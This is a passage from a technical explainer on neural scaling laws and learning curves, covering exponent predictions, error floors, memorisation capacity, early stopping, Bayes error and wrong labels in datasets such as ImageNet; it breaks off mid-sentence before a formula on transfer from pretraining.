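Bahri and colleagues apply the coin result and the dimension argument to different situations. If a fixed model has far more training examples than parameters, its remaining error comes from random variation in the examples, as with the coin. They call this situation "variance-limited" and predict that the loss approaches its floor with an exponent of −1, regardless of the dataset or model design. They trained fully connected and convolutional networks with about 1,000 parameters on much larger training sets, and the exponents closely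 matched the prediction.

When a network has more than enough parameters, its error is limited by how finely the training examples cover the data manifold. In this "resolution-limited" case, the exponent depends on the data and is usually between 0 and −1. Bahri and colleagues consider this case closer to how practitioners train real networks.

*Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) refines the division for linear models. Whether a model has too many parameters or too few, either data or model size is the bottleneck. Increasing the bottleneck resource gives the data-dependent exponent, and increasing the other gives −1.

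The fixed-size translation networks in the Baidu study approached their floors with exponents far shallower than −1, but this does not refute the prediction of −1. That prediction is for smooth losses and for data that far outnumber the parameters. The networks had tens of millions of parameters and were trained on at most about 130 million tokens of English, and the study measured error by counting wrong tokens, which is not a smooth loss.

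### Predicting the exponent from the text itself

Each of these formulas contains s, d or a, which are hard to measure on real data. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) instead uses two quantities that can be measured in a body of text.

The first quantity is how much a longer context helps in predicting the next token. Even a perfect predictor that sees the previous m tokens remains uncertain about the next one. As m grows, this uncertainty approaches a limit, and the team assumes that its distance from the limit shrinks as m^(−γ). The second quantity is how strongly tokens m places apart are correlated, which the team assumes falls as m^(−β).

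The coin result links the two. A correlation estimated from n tokens has a random error of about n^(−1/2), so a model can detect the link between tokens m places apart only if m^(−β) is larger than that. The longest usable context is therefore

m* ∝ n^(1/(2β))

With more data, the model can use tokens from further back. Inserting m* into the formula for the remaining uncertainty gives

loss(n) − floor ∝ n^(−γ/(2β))

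The team measured γ and β on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then trained transformers from scratch on increasing amounts of text from each and fitted the slope of the learning curve, starting with the smallest training sets. The ranges for the observed exponents are 95% confidence intervals.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
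| --- | --- | --- |
| γ (gain from longer context) | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| β (decay of correlations) | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted exponent | −0.185 ± 0.013 | −0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Observed, first 5 points | −0.177 to −0.195 | −0.132 to −0.155 |
| Observed, all fitted points | −0.149 to −0.175 (12 points) | −0.147 to −0.161 (8 points) |

The predictions agree well with the observations, and no constant was adjusted to fit the learning curves. On TinyStories, doubling the usable context takes 2^(1.76), or about 3.4, times as much data. The TinyStories slope becomes shallower as the fit includes larger training sets, until it barely overlaps the prediction. The team expects a deviation like this once the usable context approaches the model's maximum context length.

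In another test, the team plotted a separate learning curve for each context length. The curves differed widely, but after rescaling by γ and β they fell onto a single curve. The match was weaker for a LLaMA-style model on TinyStories, where the curves lined up best with β between 0.6 and 0.7, below the measured range.

The two measurements have some weaknesses. Counting every possible context is infeasible, so the team estimated γ from the losses of trained models, although models of several designs gave consistent estimates. For WikiText, the central estimate is based on only three points. The team also describes fitting both γ and the observed slopes to the whole loss, while the formula applies only to the loss above the floor. Subtracting a floor would steepen both, so part of the error may cancel when they are compared.

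The experiments covered contexts of a few tens of tokens, while current language models train on trillions of tokens and accept contexts of 100,000 or more. On WikiText, the correlations already decay differently beyond about 32 tokens, so the theory would predict a different slope with much more data. The theory also requires the model to learn quickly how to use the tokens within its reach. Cagnetta and colleagues expect that shallow networks and linear methods will not do this and will have flatter learning curves.

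### Shared exponents and different datasets

Different network designs tend to share an exponent on the same data, while exponents differ widely between datasets. The rare-case account explains both facts because its exponent depends only on how often the cases occur. Suppose a weaker design needs ten examples of a case to learn it. The border then moves from about 1 in n to about 10 in n, as if the network had a tenth of the data. With s = 0.5, its error is about 2.2 times as high at every training-set size, and the two curves are parallel, like those of the Baidu networks.

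However, nobody has counted the cases in a collection of photographs, so researchers can only infer s from the slope it is supposed to explain. Another problem is that changing the loss function changes only the constant in Hutter's model, but the Baidu image networks had a different exponent under each of three error measures. Those fits left out the floor, which may account for some of the difference.

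Under the dimension account, the exponent also depends mainly on the data. When Bahri and colleagues merged the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into broader ones, the exponent did not visibly change. Adding random noise to the CIFAR-10 images strongly affected the exponent, which suggests that it depends more on the inputs than on the labels.

The strengths of patterns, unlike the frequencies of cases, depend partly on the network, so this account also allows for exceptions. Bahri and colleagues found that the slope steepened as a network got wider, up to a critical width, and changed less with depth. The account could also accommodate the fully connected networks that had their own exponents on digits, and the simulated optimizer that steepened the curve by rescaling its updates. This flexibility is also a weakness, because few measured slopes could contradict the account.

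The language theory has passed both tests so far, but on only two datasets. GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style models had compatible slopes on TinyStories, and the theory correctly predicted a shallower slope for WikiText.

Some recent papers dispute that exponents differ between datasets. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) proposes that generic mechanisms determine the pretraining exponents, and that the data and architecture change only the coefficients. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) derives a data exponent of −1/3 from softmax, the function that turns a network's raw scores into probabilities. The derivation does not require a power law in the data, and the paper cites preliminary agreement with open-source language models. Cagnetta and colleagues also note that *On the origin of neural scaling laws* observed power-law curves on artificial data without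 explicit power laws, such as random walks on graphs.

The hypothesis explains shared exponents directly, but the slopes of −0.15 to −0.19 on the two texts are only about half as steep as −1/3. Exponents on large tables vary far more widely, though the hypothesis concerns pretraining, not tables. The best defence of the hypothesis is that assuming a floor can make an exponent several times steeper, as with the Baidu word models, so some apparent differences between datasets may reflect different floors, which nobody has measured accurately.

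### One shape, several causes

Novikov objects to inferring any cause from the shape of a curve, because different mechanisms produce the same shape. Each could, for example, give an exponent of −1/3:

| Mechanism | Condition for an exponent of −1/3 |
| --- | --- |
| Rare cases | Probabilities fall as k^(−1.5) |
| Smooth function, interpolated without noise | The data have about 12 dimensions |
| Patterns in order of strength | Strengths fall as i^(−1.33) |
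| Usable context in text | γ is two-thirds of β |
| Softmax | None on the data |

Novikov adds a mechanism that doesn't depend on rare cases or manifolds. If many learners, or many skills within one learner, each improve exponentially but at different speeds, their average error can follow a power law. The average is exactly a power law if the speeds follow a gamma distribution. The rare-case sum is similar, because each case contributes an exponential term, p_k·e^(−p_k·n), and the total looks like a power law.

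Novikov concludes that no one can judge the structure of the learning system from the curve. He notes that even distinguishing a power law from a single exponential takes a wide range of measurements.

The objection applies to the curve on its own, so researchers can get around it by measuring the supposed cause separately or by changing it. Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ and β before comparing slopes, while Bahri and colleagues changed the supposed cause by adding noise to the images. Researchers could test the rare-case account similarly by taking a dataset with known case frequencies, making the cases equally common and checking whether the power law turns into an exponential.

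## Flattening when the model is too small to fit its training data

As the training set grows while the network and its settings stay fixed, training error rises and test error falls. On a small set, the network memorises every example, so training error is zero and test error is high. Once the set exceeds the network's capacity, training can no longer find parameters that fit every example, and training error rises above zero. Test error keeps falling because learning a pattern shared by many examples now lowers the training loss more than memorising one example does. With enough data, the training set represents all possible inputs so well that training and test error are practically the same. Both level off at the lowest error this network can reach with this training method. The learning curves of the small speech networks in the Baidu study flattened because of this limit.

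The invented ten-class curve, 0.05 + 4·n^(−0.4), can show the effect of model size. Suppose its floor of 0.05 comes entirely from the data, and a network too small to represent the best rule adds a model term to this floor. A small network with a model term of 0.10 then has a floor of 0.15, and a larger network with a model term of 0.02 has a floor of 0.07. In the table, training error is as far below the floor as test error is above it, but never less than zero.

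| Training examples | Small network, training error | Small network, test error | Larger network, training error | Larger network, test error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 100,000 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.134 | 0.166 | 0.054 | 0.086 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.144 | 0.156 | 0.064 | 0.076 |

The small network's training error rises above zero at about 3,700 training photographs, and the larger network's at about 25,000. At ten million photographs, ten times more data would lower the small network's test error by 0.4 percentage points, while switching to the larger network would lower it by 8 points.

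### Estimating the floor before the curve flattens

The mirror-image rule in the table dates from 1993, when Cortes, Jackel and colleagues, in *Learning Curves*, wanted to avoid spending weeks training poor classifiers on a full database. With c for the floor, as in the three-constant formula, their model is

test error = c + a·n^(−b)

training error = c − a·n^(−b)

The test and training errors add up to 2c and differ by 2a·n^(−b). On log-log axes, the sum is a flat line and the difference is a straight line with slope −b. Half the sum is therefore the floor, which can be calculated long before the test error flattens. At 10,000 photographs, the small network in the table has a test error of 0.25 and a training error of 0.05, and half their sum is the floor, 0.15. If the two scales differ, the difference is still a straight line, but a weighted sum of the errors is constant instead of the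 plain sum.

Cortes and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. For a linear classifier that separated 0–4 from 5–9, they used errors measured with at most 2,560 training examples to predict the curves for several times as many. They also used three measurements to forecast the error of a modified LeNet, an early image network, when trained on 60,000 digits. The forecast was less than half the error of the original LeNet, which justified three weeks of training. The measured error agreed well with the forecast.

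The method works only once training error rises above zero. While a network still memorises all its training data, the sum is just the test error. The larger network in the table would have an estimated floor of 0.16 at 1,000 photographs and 0.085 at 10,000, against a true 0.07. Many image networks reach zero training error on all the available data, so their training error gives no information about the floor. Test error alone is a poor substitute, because Hoiem and colleagues found that floors fitted to a few points are unstable.

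### One formula for data and model size

The floor of Cortes and colleagues belongs to a single network. Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, made it depend on the number of parameters, m:

e = a·n^(−α) + b·m^(−β) + c

More data shrinks only the first term, so the error of a fixed network flattens at b·m^(−β) + c. A larger network shrinks only the second term, so if the training set is fixed, the error flattens at a·n^(−α) + c. If β were 0.5 in the ten-class example, lowering the second term from 0.10 to 0.02 would take 25 times as many parameters.

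This sum grows without limit as n or m approaches zero, but no error should exceed the guess level g. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore put the sum inside an outer function. They wrote it with a complex number, but it is equivalent to

error = g·e/√(e² + η²)

The constant η sets where the curve leaves the guess level. The error is 99.5% of the guess level when e is ten times η, 71% when e equals η, and about 10% when e is a tenth of η. For smaller e, the error is nearly proportional to e, so it closely follows the power laws. The researchers chose this function for convenience and claim no theoretical basis for it.

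They fitted the formula to nine datasets. For each one, they repeatedly halved the training set, down to 1/32 or 1/64, and changed the network's width to vary the number of parameters by factors of four, keeping all other settings fixed. The last column below is the error that the fitted constants imply for unlimited data and parameters.

| Dataset | Size of collection | Data exponent | Model exponent | Implied floor |
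| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 1.2 million images | −0.75 | −0.61 | 19% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 60,000 images | −0.66 | −0.53 | 0% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 60,000 images | −0.70 | −0.51 | 10% |
| DTD (textures) | 5,640 images | −0.40 | −1.16 | 0% |
| Aircraft | 10,000 images | −1.10 | −0.83 | 0% |
| UCF101 (human actions) | 13,000 images | −0.93 | −0.54 | 0% |
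| Penn Treebank (news text) | 0.9 million words | −0.81 | −0.34 | 3.8 nats |
| WikiText-2 (Wikipedia) | 2 million words | −1.01 | −0.22 | 3.9 nats |
| WikiText-103 (Wikipedia) | 100 million words | −0.74 | −0.56 | 3.2 nats |

For each dataset, the researchers fitted at most six constants to 42 to 49 combinations of data size and model size. To test the formula, they left out a tenth of the combinations at a time and predicted their errors from the rest. The predictions differed from the measured errors by less than 1% on average, with a standard deviation below 5%. These percentages are relative to the error, so 5% of a 20% error rate is one percentage point. On CIFAR-100, the formula fitted about as well for three network designs and two optimizers.

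In a harder test, of extrapolation, the researchers fitted the formula only to networks with at most 1/16 of the parameters, trained on at most 1/8 of the data, and then predicted the results for larger combinations. The average deviation was 4.5% on ImageNet, with a standard deviation of 4.7%, and 0.5% on WikiText-103, with a standard deviation of 1.7%. Positive and negative deviations cancel in these averages, so the standard deviations better indicate how far off a single forecast might be. Forecasts were poor when the small networks did little better than guessing, as happened on the datasets of aircraft, textures and human actions.

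The fitted constants are less reliable than the forecasts. Four of the six image datasets have a fitted floor of practically zero, which would mean that enough photographs lead to perfect classification. More likely, the measured errors were all too far above the floor to locate it. Rosenfeld and colleagues describe c as intrinsic to the dataset, but they only widened one type of network with one set of training settings. The 19% for ImageNet therefore includes any error that a different design or better settings would have removed.

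The formula also rules out some things that happen in practice. Its first term is independent of m, so the curves of two networks can never cross. Error can also never rise with more data or parameters, yet on the human-action images it rose slightly for the largest networks.

The formula can help decide when to enlarge the network instead of the dataset. If training compute is proportional to n·m, reaching a given error takes the least compute when the data term is β/α times the model term. On ImageNet that ratio is about 0.8, so a team using compute efficiently would enlarge both together and never reach the plateau of a fixed network.

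### The interpolation threshold and memorisation capacity

Training error rises above zero at the interpolation threshold. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, call a network's capacity under a given training procedure its "effective model complexity". In practice, they counted a training error of up to 10% as a fit. Longer training raises this capacity, while wrong labels and augmentation lower it, so the same network can fall on either side of the threshold depending on how it is trained. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, compare the threshold to a phase transition between underfitting and overfitting.

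Near the dataset size at which a model can no longer fit all its training data, test error can stay level over a long range of sizes, as it did for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, or even rise to a peak. Such a plateau can look like the lowest error the model can reach, although error may fall again with more data.

Researchers can measure a model's capacity in bits by training it on random data. No rule predicts a random token, so a model can beat guessing only by memorizing. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small transformers on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities, so one sequence carries 704 bits. The amount stored rose with dataset size, then leveled off at about 3.5 bits per parameter in 16-bit precision and 3.8 in 32-bit precision. A model with 6.9 million parameters stored about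 25 million bits, the equivalent of roughly 36,000 sequences.

| Study | What the model memorised | Bits per parameter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Morris and colleagues | Random tokens, transformers trained from scratch | 3.5 to 3.8 |
| Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* | Random tokens, retraining all parameters of a small pretrained model | 3.95 |
| The same study | Random tokens, small add-on modules (LoRA adapters) on a frozen model | 2.0 to 3.4 |
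| Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random answers to short equations, two-layer transformers | 0.785 |

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits, based partly on an earlier estimate of 2 bits that used invented facts. Song and Ye's figure shows that the range does not cover every architecture and task.

Tan and colleagues also found a limit unrelated to the number of parameters. An adapter on a frozen network with random parameters stored only 0.71 bits per parameter, because the frozen output layer limited every token's probability to about 2%. Adding one trainable number that rescaled the outputs raised storage to 3.23 bits per parameter.

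A random label for one of ten classes contains 3.3 bits, so a network that stores 3.5 bits per parameter could memorize about one label per parameter. The image networks of Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues usually memorized fewer. *Memorization in image classification* (Attri and Guth, 2026) measured how much smaller a network can be when the labels are true, by training convolutional networks of eight widths on five fractions of CIFAR-10. Each time the number of images doubled, fitting them took about 15% to 32% more width with true labels, 32% with random labels, and 41% to 62% with random labels and random pixels.

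Song and Ye trained networks on division modulo 113, which follows an exact rule. A network would need about 55,000 parameters to fit their 6,328 training equations if the answers were random. The smallest networks to master the task had slightly fewer parameters, which was enough because they had learned the rule. Somewhat larger networks could have memorised the answers, but they also learned the rule straight away because it took fewer passes over the data than memorising.

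### Other reasons for training error above zero

Training error can stay above zero for several reasons, and only some of them flatten the learning curve.

| Reason | Effect on test error as data grow |
| --- | --- |
| Too few parameters | Flattens at the model's floor |
| Training that fails or ends too soon | Flattens above the model's floor, sometimes at the guess level |
| Well-timed early stopping | No flattening, and often a lower error |
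| Contradictory labels | No flattening from this cause if the test labels are correct |
| Strong regularization | Flattens if the strength stays fixed and too high |
| Seeing each example only once | No flattening from this cause |

An undertrained model looks much like one that is too small. Song and Ye found that the number of passes needed to memorise random answers depends on how full the model is, meaning the bits in the data divided by the model's capacity. Their fitted formula gives about 37 passes for a model that is one-tenth full and about 3,100 for one that is half full. If a team stopped every run after 200 passes, training error would be above zero once the model was about a quarter full, and they might wrongly conclude that it needed more parameters. In the study by Tan and colleagues, measurements after 16,000 training steps were 14% to 34% below those after 256,000.

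Training for a fixed number of updates, rather than a fixed number of passes over the data, can also leave a model undertrained on large datasets. In Attri and Guth's widest-margin case, a network with ample spare capacity, their fitted formula gives about 59 passes to fit 95% of 3,125 randomly labelled images and about 36 passes to fit 95% of 50,000. But a pass over the larger set contains 16 times as many updates, so the total number of updates still rises about tenfold.

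Contradictory labels keep training error above zero at any model size. If one photograph of a cat appears three times in the training set, twice labelled "cat" and once "dog", no model can match all three labels. A model that predicts the majority label is still right about the photograph, and its error on correctly labelled test photographs can keep falling. If the test labels contain the same contradictions, the data sets a floor on test error, discussed in the next section. A large enough network can, however, memorise wrong labels on photographs that appear only once.

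Cortes and colleagues adjusted the error floor of their digit classifiers by changing the strength of weight decay. The higher the floor, the more slowly the error approached it. Weight decay that suits 1,000 examples may therefore be too strong for a million. Moderate weight decay makes the training examples harder to fit but often lowers test error, as it did for the language models of Kim and colleagues.

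Early stopping has a similar effect to weight decay. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, compared the two for a broad family of smooth problems with a single valley in the loss. At matching points, the angle between the two parameter vectors was at most 45 degrees, and the ratio of their lengths was between 0.585 and 3.415.

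**Single-pass training.** In language-model pretraining, the model usually sees each piece of text once, so the training loss on a batch, calculated before the update, is a test loss. Training and test loss are therefore almost equal throughout, at any model size. When a model trains on the same data repeatedly, equal training and test errors well above zero suggest that it is too small, but in single-pass training they don't. Training a larger model on the same text would show whether model size is the limit.

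Single-pass training does not itself create a floor, because every additional example brings new information and another chance to update the model. Wu and colleagues cite theoretical results for linear regression in which a single pass reaches the lowest possible error as the data grow. Memorising the training text would be impossible anyway. For example, Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7,000 gigabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store only 3.6 gigabytes, or about 0.002 bits per token.

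### Whether good test error requires zero training error

Language models make useful predictions with a training loss far above zero, and a network with zero training error can still predict poorly on new data. Attri and Guth trained 20 networks from different random starts on the same randomly labelled photographs. The networks agreed almost perfectly on the training images, but on new images their accuracy was near chance, and their predictions differed more from one another as they became more confident.

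Networks that fit all their training data often work well. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) describes a newer "best practice" of choosing networks large enough to reach zero training loss easily. Whether this works well is disputed for noisy data, where a perfect fit means memorising wrong answers.

Wu and colleagues proved that stopping training early is better for logistic regression, a linear classifier, when the labels are noisy and the inputs have more dimensions than there are examples. With the best stopping time, the error approaches the lowest possible value as the number of examples grows. For a broad class of these problems, as the target excess error shrinks, the number of examples needed grows polynomially with early stopping, but at least exponentially for any classifier that fits every training label. The proof assumes that the best stopping time is known.

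*Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) proves a related result for smooth functions of a fixed number of inputs. If a function passes through every noisy training point and is nearly as smooth as such a function can be, its test error stays above the best possible by a constant amount, however many points there are. The learning curve then flattens at this higher error even though training error is zero, and a larger model would not help.

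Early stopping may not help large image networks, even when some training labels are random. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 7,000 photographs, of which 1,400 showed cars with random "cat" or "dog" labels. They measured test error only on new photographs of cats and dogs. Test error eventually rose in smaller or shallower networks as they memorised the cars. The larger, deeper convolutional networks had their lowest test error after memorising every car, and stopping early gave no visible benefit. The result held when the random labels were on cats and dogs instead.

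A mathematical model with fixed features can reproduce both outcomes if the balance is changed between the part that learns the shared rule and the part that stores exceptions. On one side of a critical balance, training should stop early. On the other side, test error falls until the fit is perfect. A perfect fit at the critical balance itself gives the lowest test error of all the cases considered, at any stopping time. The analysis does not explain how deep networks reach a similarly favourable balance during training.

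## Flattening when the data set a lower limit on error

Error can stop falling because the network is too small, and a larger network can remove that limit. Other limits come from the data and apply to every network trained on them. The inputs may not determine the answer, the labels may be wrong, or the training examples may differ from those the model is used on. These causes all produce the same plateau on a learning curve, but each needs a different remedy.

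### Bayes error

Suppose a classifier must decide whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog, and η is the probability that the right label is "cat", given everything visible in the photograph. The best guess is the more likely class, and that guess is wrong with probability min(η, 1 − η). The Bayes error is the average of this probability over all photographs. If three photographs have η equal to 0.99, 0.9 and 0.6, the lowest possible error on them is (0.01 + 0.1 + 0.4)/3, or 17%.

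Nobody knows η for a real photograph, but the share of fifty people who label it "cat" is an estimate. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) tried this in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, using CIFAR-10 with its ten classes merged into animals and everything else. They took the labels from CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 human labels for each of the 10,000 test images. Putting these labels straight into the formula gave a Bayes error above the test error of a Vision Transformer that made five mistakes in 10,000. A classifier can beat the Bayes error only by luck, so the estimate was too high.

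Ushio and colleagues trace the problem to the way people made the labels. The builders of CIFAR-10 searched the web for the class names, then shrank the pictures to 32 by 32 pixels. The CIFAR-10H annotators saw only the shrunken versions and were less sure. As *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) points out, shrinking a picture makes its class much more uncertain. A dataset's Bayes error is therefore higher after shrinking than at full size, although the network's five mistakes suggest that the higher error is still tiny for these two classes.

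Their remedy, isotonic calibration, keeps only the order in which the annotators' answers rank the images and replaces the shares themselves with the non-decreasing values that best match the original labels. This brought the estimates down to a plausible level. Since the true Bayes error of a real dataset is unknown, they compared methods by adding known amounts of label noise and checking whether each method's estimate rose accordingly. Isotonic calibration was among the best on most datasets.

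Even with faithful annotators, an estimate of the lower limit on error from 50 labels per image can be too low by up to 0.28 percentage points, more than five times the Vision Transformer's error. Repeated labelling can therefore distinguish a limit of 10% from one of 1%, but it cannot accurately estimate a limit close to zero.

### Inputs that leave out what matters

Adding training examples does not lower the Bayes error, but adding richer inputs does. A Dutch forecasting competition, described in *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026), shows by how much. In the competition, 147 researchers tried to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. One dataset came from population registers, which record income, family and residence, and had four million people for training. The other was a survey that asked people whether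 and when they wanted children, and had about 1,000 people for training.

The team scored predictions by F1, the harmonic mean of the share of predicted births that happened and the share of actual births that the model predicted. A perfect score is 1. The best register model scored 0.59, with only marginal gains beyond about 100,000 people. The best survey model scored 0.76. Part of the gap arose because more of the survey's respondents had a child (22% against 15%), which makes a high F1 easier to reach. After the team adjusted for this, the survey model scored 0.63 (confidence interval 0.56 to 0.69). On the same people, the register model had a larger squared error than the survey model.

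Models trained on a thousand survey responses that included a question about wanting children predicted at least as well as models trained on four million rows without it. Two survey models scored substantially lower when the team retrained them without that question. The choice of method mattered far less, since a transformer and a fine-tuned language model both scored 0.57 on the register data, just behind the winning decision trees.

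Sivak and colleagues also estimated the limit that chance alone places on the predictions. They simulated a population in which births depend only on age, partnership, intentions and chance, which affects conception, miscarriage and failed contraception. A model given the first three scored between 0.88 and 0.96 on simulated register data, depending on how many births result from failed contraception. The register curve therefore flattened far below this limit. The simulation omits other chance events, such as couples separating, so the real limit is probably lower.

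Overestimating the error floor can make removable error look permanent. *SC3* (Ramani, Arora and colleagues, 2026) studied models that predict the base-10 logarithm of how much of a substance dissolves in a given solvent. Chemists often cite a disagreement between laboratories of 0.6 to 0.8 on this scale as the noise limit. Across 481 combinations of substance and solvent that more than one source had measured, the paper found an average disagreement of 0.106. The range of 0.6 to 0.8 matches the worst 5% to 10% of cases.

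The best of their 31 models had an error of about 0.53, which is below the old estimate of the limit but about five times the new estimate of 0.106, so most of the error now appears removable. The team fitted the three-constant formula to the learning curves and found floors well above 0.106. They concluded that the problem is how the models represent molecules, not the amount of data. Pretraining on about a million computed energies of dissolved molecules closed part of the gap, which supports this reading. But the training set's 61,403 rows cover only 1,144 different substances, and none of the test substances are among them. Measuring more substances might therefore help where more measurements of the same ones do not.

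### Image reconstruction

When noise has destroyed part of the input, no model can recover it fully. A denoising network takes a photograph with random noise added to every pixel and estimates the clean original. In *Scaling Laws For Deep Learning Based Image Reconstruction*, Klug and Heckel trained U-Nets, a standard design for such tasks, on 100 to 100,000 photographs. They tried networks with 0.1 to 46.5 million parameters and kept the best one for each amount of data. They measured quality by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic score in decibels that rises as the squared error falls. PSNR grew as a power law with an exponent of 0.0048 up to about 6,000 photographs and 0.0019 beyond that.

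These exponents look tiny beside Baidu's because PSNR is already a logarithm. The networks scored about 32 decibels, and at that level doubling a small training set added 0.11 decibels, which cuts the squared error by 2.4%. Past 6,000 photographs, doubling added 0.04 decibels, which cuts the error by 1%. The same pattern appeared in magnetic resonance imaging, where the network rebuilds a brain scan from a quarter of the usual measurements. The exponent for structural similarity, which measures how alike two images are, fell from 0.0072 below 2,500 images to 0.0026 above 5,000.

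Klug and Heckel checked two other explanations for why denoising improved more slowly as training data grew. Larger U-Nets did no better on 10,000 or 30,000 photographs, so capacity was not the limit. Training on photographs from more varied sources did not help either (32.239 decibels against 32.252). Improvement slowed in almost the same way for SwinIR, a transformer, although it still benefited from more parameters on the largest training sets. At its later rate of improvement, the U-Net would need about 150 million photographs to match SwinIR's best result.

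Their mathematical model of denoising explains the bend. If the clean signals vary in d independent directions and the noise has variance σ², the best linear denoiser has an error of σ²/(1 + σ²), or 0.2 for a variance of 0.25. Learning from N examples adds a second error that shrinks roughly as 1/N. Once the second error is much smaller than the first, more examples reduce the total error very little.

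Cleaner inputs lower this floor. In preliminary runs with 40% less noise per pixel, the U-Net scored about 1.3 decibels higher. At the slower rate of improvement, the training set would have to double about 30 times to produce the same gain. Both learning curves were still improving slowly, and the test images resembled the training images, so larger and more varied collections might still help on other kinds of images.

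### Wrong labels in the training data

Random mistakes in the training labels make each example less useful, but they need not create a floor. Suppose an annotator flips each label in a two-class problem with probability q. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) derives that D such labels are worth about D·(1 − 2q)² clean ones, provided that the training loss corrects for the flips. The correction divides by 1 − 2q, which multiplies the variance of the loss by 1/(1 − 2q)², so it takes that many times as many examples to average the noise down to the same level. A dataset with 10% of its labels flipped is worth 64% as many clean examples, one with 20% flipped is worth 36%, and one with 40% flipped is worth 4%. On a curve with an exponent of −0.3, flipping 20% of the labels raises the error by 36% at every size, so the curve stays parallel to the clean one on log-log axes.

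This result holds only if the label flips do not depend on the input and training keeps the model from memorising them. A model that fits every noisy label can level off above the best possible error. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) separates the effects of noise in test and training labels, using a simplified model that trains repeatedly on the same data. Noise in the test labels adds a constant to the loss. Noise in the training labels changes the fitted model, and this effect need not stay small as the dataset grows. An ensemble does not average this effect away, because all its members learned from the same wrong labels.

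Systematic labelling mistakes set a lower limit on error. If annotators regularly take one species of snake for another, a model with unlimited data will learn to make the same mistake. Only better labels help, either from experts or from a source that doesn't share the mistake. The problem may become more common as developers use language models to label whole datasets, because a single model can repeat the same mistake thousands of times. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) cites a study by Li and Sen in which label errors harmed fine-tuned language models more than grammar or typing errors did.

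### Wrong labels in the test set

When a test label is wrong, a correct answer is counted as a mistake, so even a perfect classifier has a measured error above zero. The best evidence on the size of this effect comes from ImageNet. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled all 50,000 validation photographs with trained annotators and model assistance, allowing several labels per photograph.

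| What the photograph shows | Photographs | Share | Is the original label right? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One ImageNet class | 28,685 | 57.4% | Yes |
| Several ImageNet classes | 15,279 | 30.6% | Yes, as one of several |
| One ImageNet class | 2,763 | 5.5% | No |
| Several ImageNet classes | 1,387 | 2.8% | No |
| No ImageNet class | 1,886 | 3.8% | No |

The last three rows add up to the 12% of labels that Volkov and colleagues report as wrong. A classifier that always answered correctly would therefore score at most 88% on the original labels. It would probably score less, because the photographs in the second row have several right answers and the original labels include only one.

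A stricter comparison uses only the 48,114 photographs that show at least one ImageNet class. On these, correct answers alone could match at most 91.4% of the original labels. EVA-02, a strong image network trained on ImageNet's labels, matches 91.3%, but some of those matches are errors. By the new labels, it is right only 91.4% of the time, and it errs on about 3% of the photographs whose original labels are correct. It must therefore have reproduced the wrong original label on at least a third of the 4,150 photographs in the third and fourth rows. It may have learned these errors from similar ones in the training set, or it may confuse the same lookalikes as the annotators did. Either way, a network can match more than 91.4% of the original labels by sharing the annotators' mistakes.

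Models that learned less from ImageNet's labels lose more accuracy when scored by the original labels. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, scored 72.5% by those labels and 77.6% by the new ones, partly because the new ones accept any of several right answers. The new labels are also imperfect, because the annotators were not experts on every species and the model predictions they saw may have influenced them.

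Benchmarks built from difficult examples contain more wrong labels, because mislabelled images look difficult when good models appear to fail on them. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examines ImageNet-Hard, half of whose 10,980 images come from ImageNet. According to its new annotations, 32% of the checked images in that half have no correct label. A low score on such a benchmark may be weak evidence that a model is poor. Missing labels can also lower scores, because a detector can lose points for finding an unlabelled object. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports that annotators who rechecked Pascal VOC, a benchmark for locating objects, found about 8% more objects in the training set and 9% more in the validation set.

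Correcting the test labels lowers the measured error without any retraining. If wrong test labels caused the entire floor of 0.05 in the invented ten-class example, the network's true error after training on a million photographs would be about 1.7% rather than the measured 6.6%, and the corrected curve would be a straight line on log-log axes.

### A gap between training and deployment data

A model can also level off because what it learns from its training examples doesn't suit the task. This is common when a pretrained network is adapted to a new task. In *Exploring the Limits of Large Scale Pre-training*, Abnar, Dehghani and colleagues (2021) collected results from more than 4,800 image networks that Google researchers had trained for other purposes. The networks had learned to classify either 303 million photographs from JFT, an internal Google collection, or 14 million from a large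 version of ImageNet. The study tested them on more than 20 other tasks, mostly by training a simple classifier on the network's features with 1 to 25 labelled examples per class.

Accuracy on most of these tasks levelled off well below 100% as pretraining accuracy rose. The team described the pattern with a formula in which e_pre is the error on the pretraining task and e_new is the error on the new one:

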